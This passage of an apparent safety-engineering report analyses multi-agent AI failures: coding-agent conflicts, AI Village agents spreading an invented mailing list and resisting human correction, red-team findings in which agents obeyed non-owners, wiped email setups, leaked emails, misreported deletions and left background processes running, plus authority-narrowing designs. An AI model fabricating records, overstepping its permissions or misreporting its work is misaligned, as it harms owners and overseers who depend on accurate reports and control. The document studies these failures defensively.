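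The two hazards are that the released program lacks a change someone needs and that it gives wrong results. The table covers the case where each agent has its own copy of the code.

| Combination | Hazardous when | Effect of a lock | Effect of version control | Effect of testing the merged code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent edits | Each leaves a needed change to the other | None | None | Reveals the gap if a test covers the change |
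| Both edit the same lines | One change replaces the other | Prevents simultaneous edits | Reports a conflict | Reveals a lost change if a test covers it |
| Both edit different lines | One change breaks something the other relies on | Prevents simultaneous edits, but not the broken assumption | Merges without warning | Reveals the fault if a test uses both changes |
| One edits an outdated copy | The other has changed the file since | None if the agent read the file before taking the lock | Reports a conflict only if the changes overlap | Reveals the fault if a test uses both changes |

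A lock prevents an agent from working from an outdated copy only if the agent must reread the file after taking the lock. The agents then work in turn, each starting from the other's finished edit. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents separate requests that required incompatible edits to the same code. When the agents worked at the same time without knowing of each other, 16% of the pairs satisfied both requests. When the second agent started from the first one's result, 54% did. A single agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of cases. Taking turns becomes impractical with many agents, because each has to wait for all those before it.

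Version control's protection also depends on the separate copies. In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents* (Mikhalev, 2026), two writers shared one Git index, the list of changes that go into the next commit. With a pause of 200 milliseconds, all 333 commits contained the other writer's file, but no commits did when the writers had separate working copies.

A conflict report arrives only after both agents have done their work. In the scripted scenarios of *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), warning agents about conflicts reduced the number of conflicts only from 13 to 12, while scheduling their tasks in advance reduced it to zero. But a scheduler must have the tasks beforehand, and separate users may send requests to agents at any time.

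The order of testing, merging and release also matters. Suppose the shared version already contains A's change, and B's is ready to merge. Tests run before the merge check B's own copy, and tests run after it check the combined code.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Merge, test, release | Safe if the tests are good enough |
| Test, merge, release | Users receive a combination that nobody has tested |
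| Merge, release, test | Users receive the fault before the test finds it |
| Test, release, merge | The release lacks B's change, and the merged code remains untested |
| Release, test, merge | The release lacks B's change, and the merged code remains untested |
| Release, merge, test | The release lacks B's change, but the next one can be safe |

A lock removes none of the five bad orders, because agents can take turns and still test too early. Version control doesn't remove them either, but it identifies which version passed the test. The release software can then refuse any other version, which rules out the second and third orders. This also prevents the release of untested changes that a third agent merges after the test. In the last three orders, the software releases an older version that may have passed its own tests, so it also needs a rule to wait for B's change.

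How often clean merges fail in practice is uncertain. Xia and colleagues tested 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a web framework, and found one failure caused by combining the changes in 834 runs. On tasks built to provoke such failures, 105 of 108 runs failed this way. The past changes had already been through human review, which may have removed incompatibilities, so neither figure gives the rate for unreviewed agent work.

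### Conflict and diffusion of responsibility

In three of the four combinations in the first table, both agents act and their work collides. In the remaining one, neither acts, because each can leave the job to the other. The broken signal at the steel plant stayed broken for the same reason. A lock can stop a second agent from acting, but it doesn't prevent this failure, because all the agents can obey the locking rules without any of them claiming the hard part of a project.

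Locks may make this worse. An agent that claims a hard task and then stalls keeps the others away from it, and an agent that avoids contested files can stay busy with easy tasks. Version control has the same limitation. An automated test can show that a feature is missing, but someone still has to be responsible for building it.

Letting agents message each other doesn't reliably solve either problem. When Mediratta and colleagues gave some pairs a shared file for messages, success on the incompatible requests rose from 16% to between 20% and 22%. The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, but recipients never read about a third of the messages and read just over a fifth before starting to edit. Some pairs agreed on a workable design and still failed because each agent left the merging to the other, or because they avoided the contested code.

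Assigning contested code to one agent seems to help. In a version where each agent also received the other's request, pairs that did this succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Ownership may not have caused the difference, since agents may find it easier to agree on an owner when the task is easy. In 15% of these conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which removes the conflict but also the benefit of having two agents.

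Two agents' changes can fail to work together even when they don't cause merge conflicts. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages between agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not raise the success rate. One pair agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. In a small test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were older than those in Mediratta's study.

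Preventing diffusion of responsibility requires different safety constraints from preventing conflict:

- Every part of the goal must have one owner, who remains responsible until that part passes its tests.
- If a part makes no progress for a set time, the software must alert someone who can reassign it.

The second constraint is necessary because an owner can also avoid the work or fail at it.

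### Larger teams

Planners introduced new conflicts. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor had its old and new systems rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its manual in July 2026. In the old system, two planners unaware of each other could each design the same component, and one run produced three separate packages for handling database queries. Other planners knew about each other but kept reversing each other's changes.

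In the new system, planners must not delegate the same design question to two parts of the project, and they record their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other worker's change or abandon their own. If a file grows so large that many agents' edits collide in it, the system blocks further changes until another agent splits it.

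Cursor also found that agents were reluctant to change core code, even when it needed changing. It now lets any agent make a focused change outside its own task, with a comment explaining the reason. Code that depends on the old design then fails to compile. This gives the agents responsible for that code feedback that a lock would not, and they find the comment and adapt their work.

With the model Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it in its second hour. The new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours and passed 80% of the tests. However, the old system also made about 70 times as many commits in its first two hours, so conflicts per commit probably fell much less than the total. Cursor made many changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

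Anthropic has also combined task claiming with a hierarchy. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and the agents claimed tasks in a database built for many simultaneous updates. The project suited this approach unusually well because a program could check each of the 60 required statements.

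A fixed hierarchy may not be essential, though. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), up to 1,024 peer agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Agents told everyone which work they were claiming and settled overlaps by message, without locks. After six hours, a single agent's version passed 33.89% of the tests, the version by 128 agents passed 50.94%, and the version by 1,024 passed 55.06%. The eightfold increase from 128 to 1,024 agents added about four percentage points. The overall pass rate also doesn't show whether any agent took on the hardest parts.

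The agents divided some responsibilities among themselves. In the largest group, several agents specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent with finished code could ask several of these specialists for help, choose the first to give a valid reply, and cancel the other requests before handing over the code. This left exactly one agent responsible for the merge.

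## Feedback loops through shared records in the AI Village

Agents that share a codebase can run the program to check whether it works. Notes, chat logs and document folders usually cannot be tested this way, so a false entry can remain in them while agents act on it. A well-documented case occurred in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest. Reid and colleagues use it to show how a fabrication can become accepted as fact, but they do not apply STPA to it, so the control analysis below is new.

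### A list of 93 people

In the Village, agents from several companies each have a computer, an email account and notes that persist from day to day, and they share a group chat. On 15 May 2025 the organisers confirmed a goal the agents had helped choose, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. From 22 May the agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. They ran for two hours a day.

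AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* gives this sequence:

1. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist.
2. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story.
3. All four agents searched for the list for four days, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed.
4. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and collected the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet added three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets.
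5. The agents gave up and accepted that there had never been a list.

The search took more than eight hours of each agent's time. Its exact dates are uncertain. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) places it around 3 June, a week before the organisers told the agents to stop looking for a venue, but the recap places o3's invention after that instruction. A language model wrote the first account, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. That account also quotes a 13 June staff message about a closely related false memory, that the sign-up form had lost some responses. Staff explained that one agent had probably made this up and that all the agents had then recorded it. The event went ahead on 18 June, and 23 people came.

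### How a record becomes its own evidence

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the agents' memory as of 2026. An agent's prompt contains its own notes, recent chat messages and its latest actions. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to add anything worth keeping to its notes, and a new session begins with the longer notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent rewrites them more briefly. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* observes that these summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts attached to them.

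A feedback loop can form when an agent's output enters a record that other agents can read. Another agent takes the entry as evidence and acts on it, which leaves a new entry. The first agent then reads the new entry, which appears to confirm its original claim.

Suppose an agent starts out 20% confident that the list exists and triples the odds with each apparent confirmation. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody measured the agents' confidence, and only illustrate the effect of counting the same evidence several times.

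| What the agent reads | Where it came from | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3's message about the list | o3's invention | 20% |
| A file with the list's name | Sonnet's response to o3 | 43% |
| Messages from agents searching for the list | The message and the file | 69% |
| Its own note that the list is missing | Those messages | 87% |
| o3's digital fingerprint of a file that is not there | A further invention by o3 | 95% |

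Every row traces back to o3, so the agent's confidence should have stayed at 20%. The inflated figure may also explain why the agents resisted correction. If a person's denial cut the odds to a tenth, an agent at 20% would drop to 2%, but an agent at 95% would drop only to 67%. Reid and colleagues point out that current benchmarks measure how readily agents switch to a wrong answer, but not how firmly they keep it afterwards.

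Agreement among the agents added little evidence. According to AI Digest's *o3*, other agents agreed to 96% of the 192 requests o3 made of them while in the Village. An agent that agrees to almost everything gives little information by agreeing, although these were requests rather than factual claims.

Some entries never start a loop. Gemini emailed its artwork for the story to all the other agents, but they ignored it and Gemini then dropped the subject. The false list spread because it came with a task, and each attempt at the task left new traces. AI Digest was still trying to work out why only some information enters the agents' collective memory.

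### Loops and chains

In the pipeline of report-writing agents, a false figure passed through each stage once. The Village had no final stage where an error would leave the system, and o3 could read the results of something it had made up.

A check just after the source can stop an error in a chain, but in a loop the error soon spreads to the file, the chat and every agent's notes. A correction then has to convince every agent, because any agent that kept the false note could bring the claim back. If a correction convinced each agent 90% of the time, independently, it would convince all four agents 66% of the time (0.9⁴). It would convince all of the 27 agents that Kozobarich counted in the later Village only 6% of the time.

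Reid and colleagues call the broader problem "shared-understanding drift", in which the agents' vocabulary, conventions and documents stop matching the facts even though each agent reasons validly from what it has. Agents can also gradually settle on an interpretation of the task that the person who set it did not intend. By their definition, drift does not need an initial error or a moment of decision. Because the list started with an error, they treat the case as a cascade that turned into drift.

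A claim can also become more exaggerated as agents repeat it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an example from October 2025, when agents with the goal of reducing global poverty promoted a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The charity Heifer International rejected the tool in two emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails to other organisations, the claim grew until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, so having the correct information was not enough to stop the loop.

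### The link that nobody drew

The hazard in the Village is that agents act on a record that nothing outside the group supports. Sonnet took an unsafe control action when it created a file with the list's name even though it had found no list. The file storage still worked correctly when it showed that a file with that name existed, much as the Mars Polar Lander's sensors worked correctly when they detected a movement of the legs.

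A typical control diagram would show the storage as a tool below each agent. Sonnet tells it to create a file, and Opus requests and receives a list of files. Each interaction looks like ordinary control of a tool, but together they form a path from Sonnet to Opus that an analyst who draws one agent's tools at a time will not see. An agent's notes are even easier to miss, because the analyst is likely to treat them as part of the agent. They are also a channel to the agent's later sessions, which have no other record of most of what happened.

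The gap matters because analysts look for faults along the arrows in their diagrams. If they draw the storage only as a tool, they will ask whether it might lose a file or return the wrong one. Drawing it as a channel between agents also leads them to ask whether the agent that wrote an entry had any basis for it, and whether the agent reading it can tell.

The analyst can find such links by listing every store that agents use and recording who can write to it and who can read it. Four agents that can all read and write one folder have 12 possible links to each other and 4 to their own later sessions. Twenty-seven agents would have 729 links of both kinds, so it is easier to draw the folder as a single box with its writers and readers marked. The analyst then traces each agent's output through the boxes. If a path leads back to the same agent without passing through an outside source, the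 system can take its own claims as input.

Any separation that the diagram assumes also needs testing. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated in a set-up that *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* describes as giving them no way to do so.

### Breaking the loop

An outside check brings in information that the agents did not produce. Two days before the event, Opus opened the sign-up form, which was a better source than the group's memory of a list, and found eight genuine responses. AI Digest notes that in September 2025 the agents discovered they could not reproduce 48% of the software bugs they had reported. Later, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini withdrew the claim in June 2026 after running basic network tests. All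 the other agents were also trying to persuade it that afternoon, so the tests may not have been the only reason.

A correction works less well when it arrives as one more message for the agents to interpret. Kozobarich describes an incident in which agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist and took a human correction as an attempt to deceive them. They treated the logs of their search as evidence that the document existed. In another case, a staff member told the agents that most of their supposed bugs were their own mistakes. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, found that Gemini 3 Pro later recorded the episode as its own discovery and left out the staff member. Later sessions therefore had the correction but no record that the staff had been right.

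Checks can also remove true entries. On 27 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had answered a reader's comment on its blog. Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on its own blog, did not find it, and announced that it did not exist. Davis (2025), who had written the comment, describes what followed in *The Best Lack All Conviction*. Opus 4.5 checked, misread the website's reply window, and published a post saying that it had hallucinated its answer. Another reader had to point out that the answer was there, twice. A check therefore has to look in the right place, and it helps if ordinary software can do it, for example by fetching the comment from its address.

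A tag showing who made an entry and on what evidence would have identified Sonnet's file as an empty file that Sonnet had created at o3's request. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging changes to shared files in this way and telling agents to give verified material more weight.

The mark also has to survive when an agent rewrites its notes. o3 sometimes invented a placeholder, such as a name for a new account, when it could not find the real data. Tekofsky suggests that o3 lost track of which data were invented as it compressed its notes. If a mark had a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Software should therefore store the mark separately from the text the agent rewrites, and add it again whenever an agent reads the entry.

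A deployer could also make entries expire, so that the software deletes or hides any entry that no one confirms from an outside source within a set time. Further mentions by agents must not extend the time, or the loop would keep the claim in the record. If the entries about the list had expired after one day and the agents had not recreated them, each agent would have lost about two hours instead of eight. However, true entries would expire too, and Binksmith reports that agents already forget useful things, such as having a Twitter account. Expiry therefore suits claims that are easy to recheck.

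Other measures helped less. Mixing models from three companies did not prevent the loop, since the false list still spread to all of them. The organisers removed o3 in November 2025 after months of false information, which was too late to prevent the harm. Reid and colleagues do not describe any of the available controls as a clean fix.

Better models should cause fewer loops because they make things up less often. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that agents from late 2025 were generally more truthful and that GPT-5.2, unlike o3, had not invented resources. She also cautions that the Village can show that a behavior is possible but not how often it occurs, because there is only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, and a fresh copy might behave differently.

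### When the record is true but out of date

Delay can cause a similar problem even when no one fabricates information. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes agents that support nuclear power plant operators. Several agents and people would share chat rooms, where one agent tracks alarms, another finds the relevant procedures, and a coordinator prepares briefings. The agents can read plant data but cannot operate the plant.

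Each agent works from a snapshot of the conversation and the data, which the software assembles when it calls the agent. If an alarm sounds while the agent is writing its answer, the agent will not receive it unless the software interrupts. The agents' histories also differ, because the software shortens them at different times and one agent may have a reading that the others lack. In Hildebrandt's example, agents in one thread assume that a pump is available after agents in another have established that it is not.

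A similar split occurred in the Village in August 2026. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* (floomf2653) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 passed a request for play money to several people but sent the follow-up to only some of them. The next day it read a conversation that contained only the request, and wrongly concluded that someone had hacked it.

Delays add up as information moves between agents. Suppose the alarm agent reads at 10:00 that the pump is working, and a summary written at 10:10 includes this. The procedure agent reads the summary and gives its advice at 10:22, based on a reading that is 22 minutes old, although the summary is only 12 minutes old. If the pump failed at 10:05, the advice is wrong even though every agent reported its information correctly. A loop makes this worse, because the alarm agent may read the summary and mistake its own old report for a second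 confirmation.

Hildebrandt proposes a set of controls, including these:

| Problem | Proposed controls |
|---|---|
| An agent answers after the plant has changed | Timestamps, freshness checks, warnings about old data, cancelling outdated answers |
| Threads and summaries give different pictures | Regular turns in which agents reconcile them |
| Replies keep triggering more replies | Limits on turns, a pause button, and "pass" messages from agents with nothing to add |
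| Agents agree without checking | A reviewer agent, and tables that link claims to evidence |
| Agents change a shared document | The writer's identity, version history, and changes that people can see |

Every reading would carry its source, time and scope, so a freshness check could use the time of the original reading (10:00 in the example) rather than that of the summary. Summaries would preserve disagreements and open questions, and separate observations from interpretations. An agent with nothing to report would send a "pass" message, so the others could tell it from a crashed agent, whose silence they might take for agreement.

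This is a design proposal, and Hildebrandt reports no test of it. The controls resemble the remedies for the Village, particularly the marks of origin and expiry, but neither source shows how well they work. Reconciliation turns and reviews also burden operators with more text to follow. Hildebrandt accepts that the controls would not remove the basic mismatch between a plant that changes continuously and agents that see it in snapshots.

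Hildebrandt suggests measuring how often agents rely on outdated information and how often summaries leave something out. He also suggests testing whether a trained operator returning after an absence can quickly use the shared records to work out the state of the plant, the open questions and the evidence for each claim. If the operator can't, Hildebrandt would count the system as inadequate, however good the individual messages look.

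## Who is responsible when agents delegate to agents

When the booking agent bought the contractor a ticket from the wrong airport, "who was responsible?" could have meant three things:

- Which controller had the duty to make sure the ticket was usable?
- Which agent's act caused the loss?
- Which person or organisation has to answer for the loss, for instance by paying for another ticket?

The booking agent had the duty, although nobody had required it to ask for missing details. Its purchase caused the loss, but a more complete request from the chatbot would have prevented the loss. Neither agent owns money or can appear in court, so a person or a company has to be responsible for what both agents did.

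STPA covers responsibility only in the sense of duty. A control structure shows gaps and overlaps in the controllers' duties, and any duty assigned without the authority or feedback needed to carry it out. Giving an agent a duty is a design decision and does not make the agent liable. Laws, contracts and company rules determine who pays or loses a job. Finding the act that caused the loss requires a record of what each agent did.

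### Whose instructions the agents followed

The three answers are easiest to tell apart when several people can give an agent instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, had an email account and took part in shared chat channels. Each also had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

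| What the agent did | Who gave the instruction | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ash wiped its own email set-up. | A non-owner | The owner, who had to reinstall it |
| Ash handed over a list of 124 emails and the text of nine. | A non-owner | The owner and the people in the emails |
| Doug and Mira each kept an ever-growing file about one person's messages. | A non-owner | The owner, whose storage it used |
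| Ash deleted records and stopped answering other users. | A non-owner | The owner and the other users |
| Ash removed members from a chat server. | A non-owner | The removed members |
| Ash emailed accusations about a named person to all its contacts. | A non-owner whom Ash treated as the owner | The accused person and the recipients |

The researchers were looking for failures, so the table shows that these failures can happen but not how often. In other tests the agents refused, for example when a non-owner asked one to forge an email's sender.

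The company that supplies the model can also control an agent. The agent Quinn, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" while answering questions about politically sensitive news. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model's provider. An owner's control diagram that showed only the agent and its users would have omitted the provider.

An agent named Ash wiped its email set-up because someone other than its owner wanted it to delete a message containing a secret. Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault, but list five candidates: the person who wanted the message deleted, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software who allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model.

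The paper does not use STPA, but the method can settle the narrower question of duty. The hazard is that the owner cannot use the email account, and the unsafe control action is that Ash resets the account while the owner still needs it. No part of the system was responsible for checking whether the person asking was entitled to order the reset. The owner had the authority to stop Ash but received no feedback until afterwards. In a later incident, Ash spent over an hour promising to leave a chat server, and one message from the owner reversed that decision. This suggests a safety constraint that the software must not make an irreversible change without the owner's approval. The constraint would have protected the email account regardless of which of the five candidates a court might have blamed.

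The owner also couldn't have relied on Ash's account. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent influences another. An agent named Ash kept a link to a set of rules that a non-owner could edit, and it shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had followed the rules and done harm, its owner would have had to trace the cause through an agent that somebody else had set up.

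### Narrowing authority at each handoff

An agent that delegates a task usually has to delegate some permissions too. The agent receiving the task should get only the permissions it needs, and never more than the delegating agent has. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that calculates these permissions outside the model, so an agent cannot widen them by asking.

Each agent's authority consists of the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it must not carry out (*X*). At a handoff, the system combines the sender's authority with the authority that the receiver's role allows:

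(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The receiver therefore keeps only permissions that appear in both sets, but inherits the prohibitions from both. An invented accounts department shows the effect:

| | What the role allows | Authority after the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Read accounts, pay invoices, email suppliers | The same |
| Orchestrator | Read accounts, pay invoices | Read accounts, pay invoices |
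| Worker | Read accounts, email suppliers | Read accounts |

The worker's role allows it to email suppliers, but the orchestrator never had that permission and so could not pass it on.

The system prohibits certain combinations of actions because agents can cause harm together even when each stays within its own permissions. For example, if one agent may read confidential documents and another may email outsiders, together they can leak the documents. The system blocks this unsafe combination of control actions by checking each request against everything done earlier in the session. According to Muruaga, the standard tokens that programs use to act for a user can record a chain of delegation, but they don't narrow the permissions at each step or restrict combinations of actions.

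Muruaga tested the system by assuming that the model had already failed and inserting the harmful request directly after the agent's first legitimate action. In one set of tests, the success rate of attempts to steal data fell from 75–100% to zero. In tests of a rule that ties actions to the declared task, destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' completion rate for legitimate work also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

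Permission systems can't determine whether an allowed action is the right one. The booking agent needed permission to buy tickets, so it could have bought the wrong one even under these rules. Spending limits can also fail when workers run in parallel. If an orchestrator has $1,000 left and gives each of three workers a limit of $1,000, together they can spend $3,000 unless the software deducts every payment from one shared total.

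### When a request looks like an approval

Even an agent with the right permissions can mistakenly treat another agent's request as proof that someone approved it. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate three roles that a single message can blur. In their example, an agent receives a message that a $100 expense claim has been approved. One agent may have delivered the message, someone else may have the right to approve the claim, and a third party may be able to make the payment.

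The researchers tested these roles on pairs of artificial office tasks. The agent received the same message in both versions of a task, but the approval was real in only one. Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super chose the restricted action more often when the message came with a verified delegation of authority than when it did not. The increase was 33 to 42 percentage points when the approval was false, and similar when it was real. Because the models could not tell the versions apart, these results show how much weight they gave to an approval from upstream, rather than poor judgment.

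Verified identity without delegated authority had a less consistent effect. It cut Nemotron's requests on false claims from 50% to zero, but left Claude at zero and Llama 4 Maverick at 98.3%. Nemotron also made far fewer requests when the claims were true, so it became more cautious rather than more accurate.

The route a message took made no large difference if its final wording stayed the same. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the route's effect depended on the model. In one setting, changing the route reduced wrongful actions by 33.3 points with GPT-5.4 but increased them by 6.7 points with Llama. Each large effect appeared in at most two of the four models, so the experiments do not identify a generally safer route.

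The most useful comparison is between what agents requested and what the software allowed. Here each request came with an invalid approval for a claim that was false:

| Model | Requested the action | Software carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros result from the design, in which ordinary software checked every approval and rejected the invalid ones. A deployer should still measure how often the model makes improper requests, since a model that does so half the time becomes dangerous as soon as someone finds a way around the check. After each of 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues gave the agent the official record, and it chose a safe alternative.

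The approval check does not verify the facts, so if one manager's signature is enough, one stolen credential can authorise a false claim. If the rule requires any two of three managers to sign, an attacker needs two credentials. Zhu and colleagues call this minimum number of credentials the authority cut. A stricter rule may also prevent justified actions. When two of three signatures were required, Claude went ahead in only 0.8% of the cases where the action was justified.

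The evidence on signatures is limited. Only Llama qualified for the main test of the authority cut, partly because the researchers excluded other models for how they behaved in a pilot. They also tried to test message delivery, approval and action in one run, but discarded the results because some intermediate agents had not passed messages on in the required format. This work doesn't show how the three safeguards perform together, or how often such failures occur in real companies.

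### Workers that outlive their parent

Delegated authority also has to end when the agent that delegated it is stopped. If a person stops an orchestrator, its workers may continue with valid credentials and no agent to receive their results. These orphaned workers can keep spending money or changing files. If an orchestrator starts four workers and each of them starts three more, stopping only the orchestrator leaves 16 agents running.

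*Agents of Chaos* reports a similar problem with ordinary programs. In a short request, a non-owner asked the agent Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two background programs on the owner's server with no condition for stopping, then reported that the setup was complete. When someone later asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly warned that the programs would be wasteful and hard to stop, but left the two existing ones running. Another agent, Flux, also responded to a short request by scheduling a job on the owner's server to check for messages indefinitely.

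In STPA terms, the permission to act lasts too long, like the travel manager's permission to buy tickets for a contractor who has left. A deployer can prevent this with four safety constraints:

- The software must keep a list of every worker and background program, with the agent that started it.
- A stop command must reach everything below the agent that receives it.
- A worker's credentials must expire when its parent stops, or after a set time if nobody renews them.
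- A worker that is partway through an irreversible action must have a safe way to stop.

The last constraint can conflict with the two before it. If a worker is moving customer records between databases, revoking its credentials halfway may leave some records in neither database. The designer has to decide in advance which actions a worker may finish after a stop command, and who takes charge of it until it finishes them. The organisation also needs someone to be responsible for the worker during that time, even though the agent that assigned its task no longer exists.

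### How well faults can be traced

Working out which agent caused a failure is slow even for experts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and discussed these until they agreed.

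For each run, the experts looked for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could use the log to identify the agent that made this error and the step where it occurred. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

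Newer methods reconstruct how information moved between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks steps that may have broken a requirement, and traces their effects to the final answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.

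*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether an agent introduced an error or only passed it on. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. Knowing which steps depended on each other gave mixed results by itself, but adding the checks on how each agent used its information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

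| Study | Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 of them, from one hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | The same 58 | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Planted errors in the same system | 84.0% | 80.9% |
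| Deng and colleagues | 300 runs with planted errors, from eight systems | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The best 2026 method finds the right step in about half of the natural failures. That gain may be smaller than it looks. When Deng and colleagues gave the whole log to the same model, GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in only 17.9% of cases, but it came within one step in 46.7%, compared with 57.1% for their method. A near miss is good enough for a developer who will read that part of the log anyway, but it is less useful for deciding which agent was at fault, because neighbouring steps often belong to different agents.

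The much higher scores on planted errors come from a newer collection called Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. This makes the cause certain, which is an advantage over expert judgment. But a planted error may stand out from the text around it, and natural failures often contain several mistakes. Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of 811 runs from one system, the orchestrator's record of its instructions differed from the log only at the planted error. They removed these records before testing because a method could have used them to find the error without diagnosing anything. Scores are higher still on single-agent runs, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out because attribution on them is nearly perfect.

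A deployer who investigates a real accident should expect results closer to those for natural failures. At 72.3% accuracy, the best method would identify the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, so it can suggest where to look first but is not reliable enough to decide who should be held liable.

Even with more accurate methods, the choice of the earliest error would be open to question. In the travel case, either agent could have prevented the loss by asking for the departure city. The chatbot acted earlier, so the rule assigns it responsibility, although the booking agent had the duty to buy a usable ticket. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure, because they assume different correct ways of doing the task, and it keeps their separate judgments instead of requiring agreement.

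Scoring only the final result can also hide what each agent did. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "masked accountability" for cases where a group's overall score conceals an agent that performed badly or acted alone.

### From cause to accountability

An agent's error still has to lead to a person or company. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate each party's share. They begin with the party's causal contribution:

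contribution = probability of the harm as things happened − probability of the harm without that party's relevant decisions.

A party bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution to the harm, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm. The standard is what a well-informed company in that role should have expected, so a company can't avoid responsibility by failing to test its product. Any remaining responsibility falls to institutions, such as regulators and certifiers, that could have closed the gap but did not.

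Suppose a software supplier's default setting raised the chance of a data leak from 10% to 40%, and the deployer's decision to skip a review raised it from 20% to 40%. The supplier's contribution would be 0.3 and the deployer's would be 0.2. If both could have foreseen the leak, the supplier would bear 1.5 times as much responsibility as the deployer.

The formula works poorly when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. If two companies' agents each send the same confidential file to the same outsider, the leak would still have happened if only one had sent it. Both contributions are then zero, so the formula assigns all responsibility to institutions, although both companies did something wrong. The probabilities are also hard to estimate, because investigators have to work out how the agents would have behaved if one party had decided differently. Hu and colleagues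 describe the contribution as a theoretical anchor that investigators can approximate from logs and repeated runs. More practically, they argue that deployers must keep those records before anything goes wrong.

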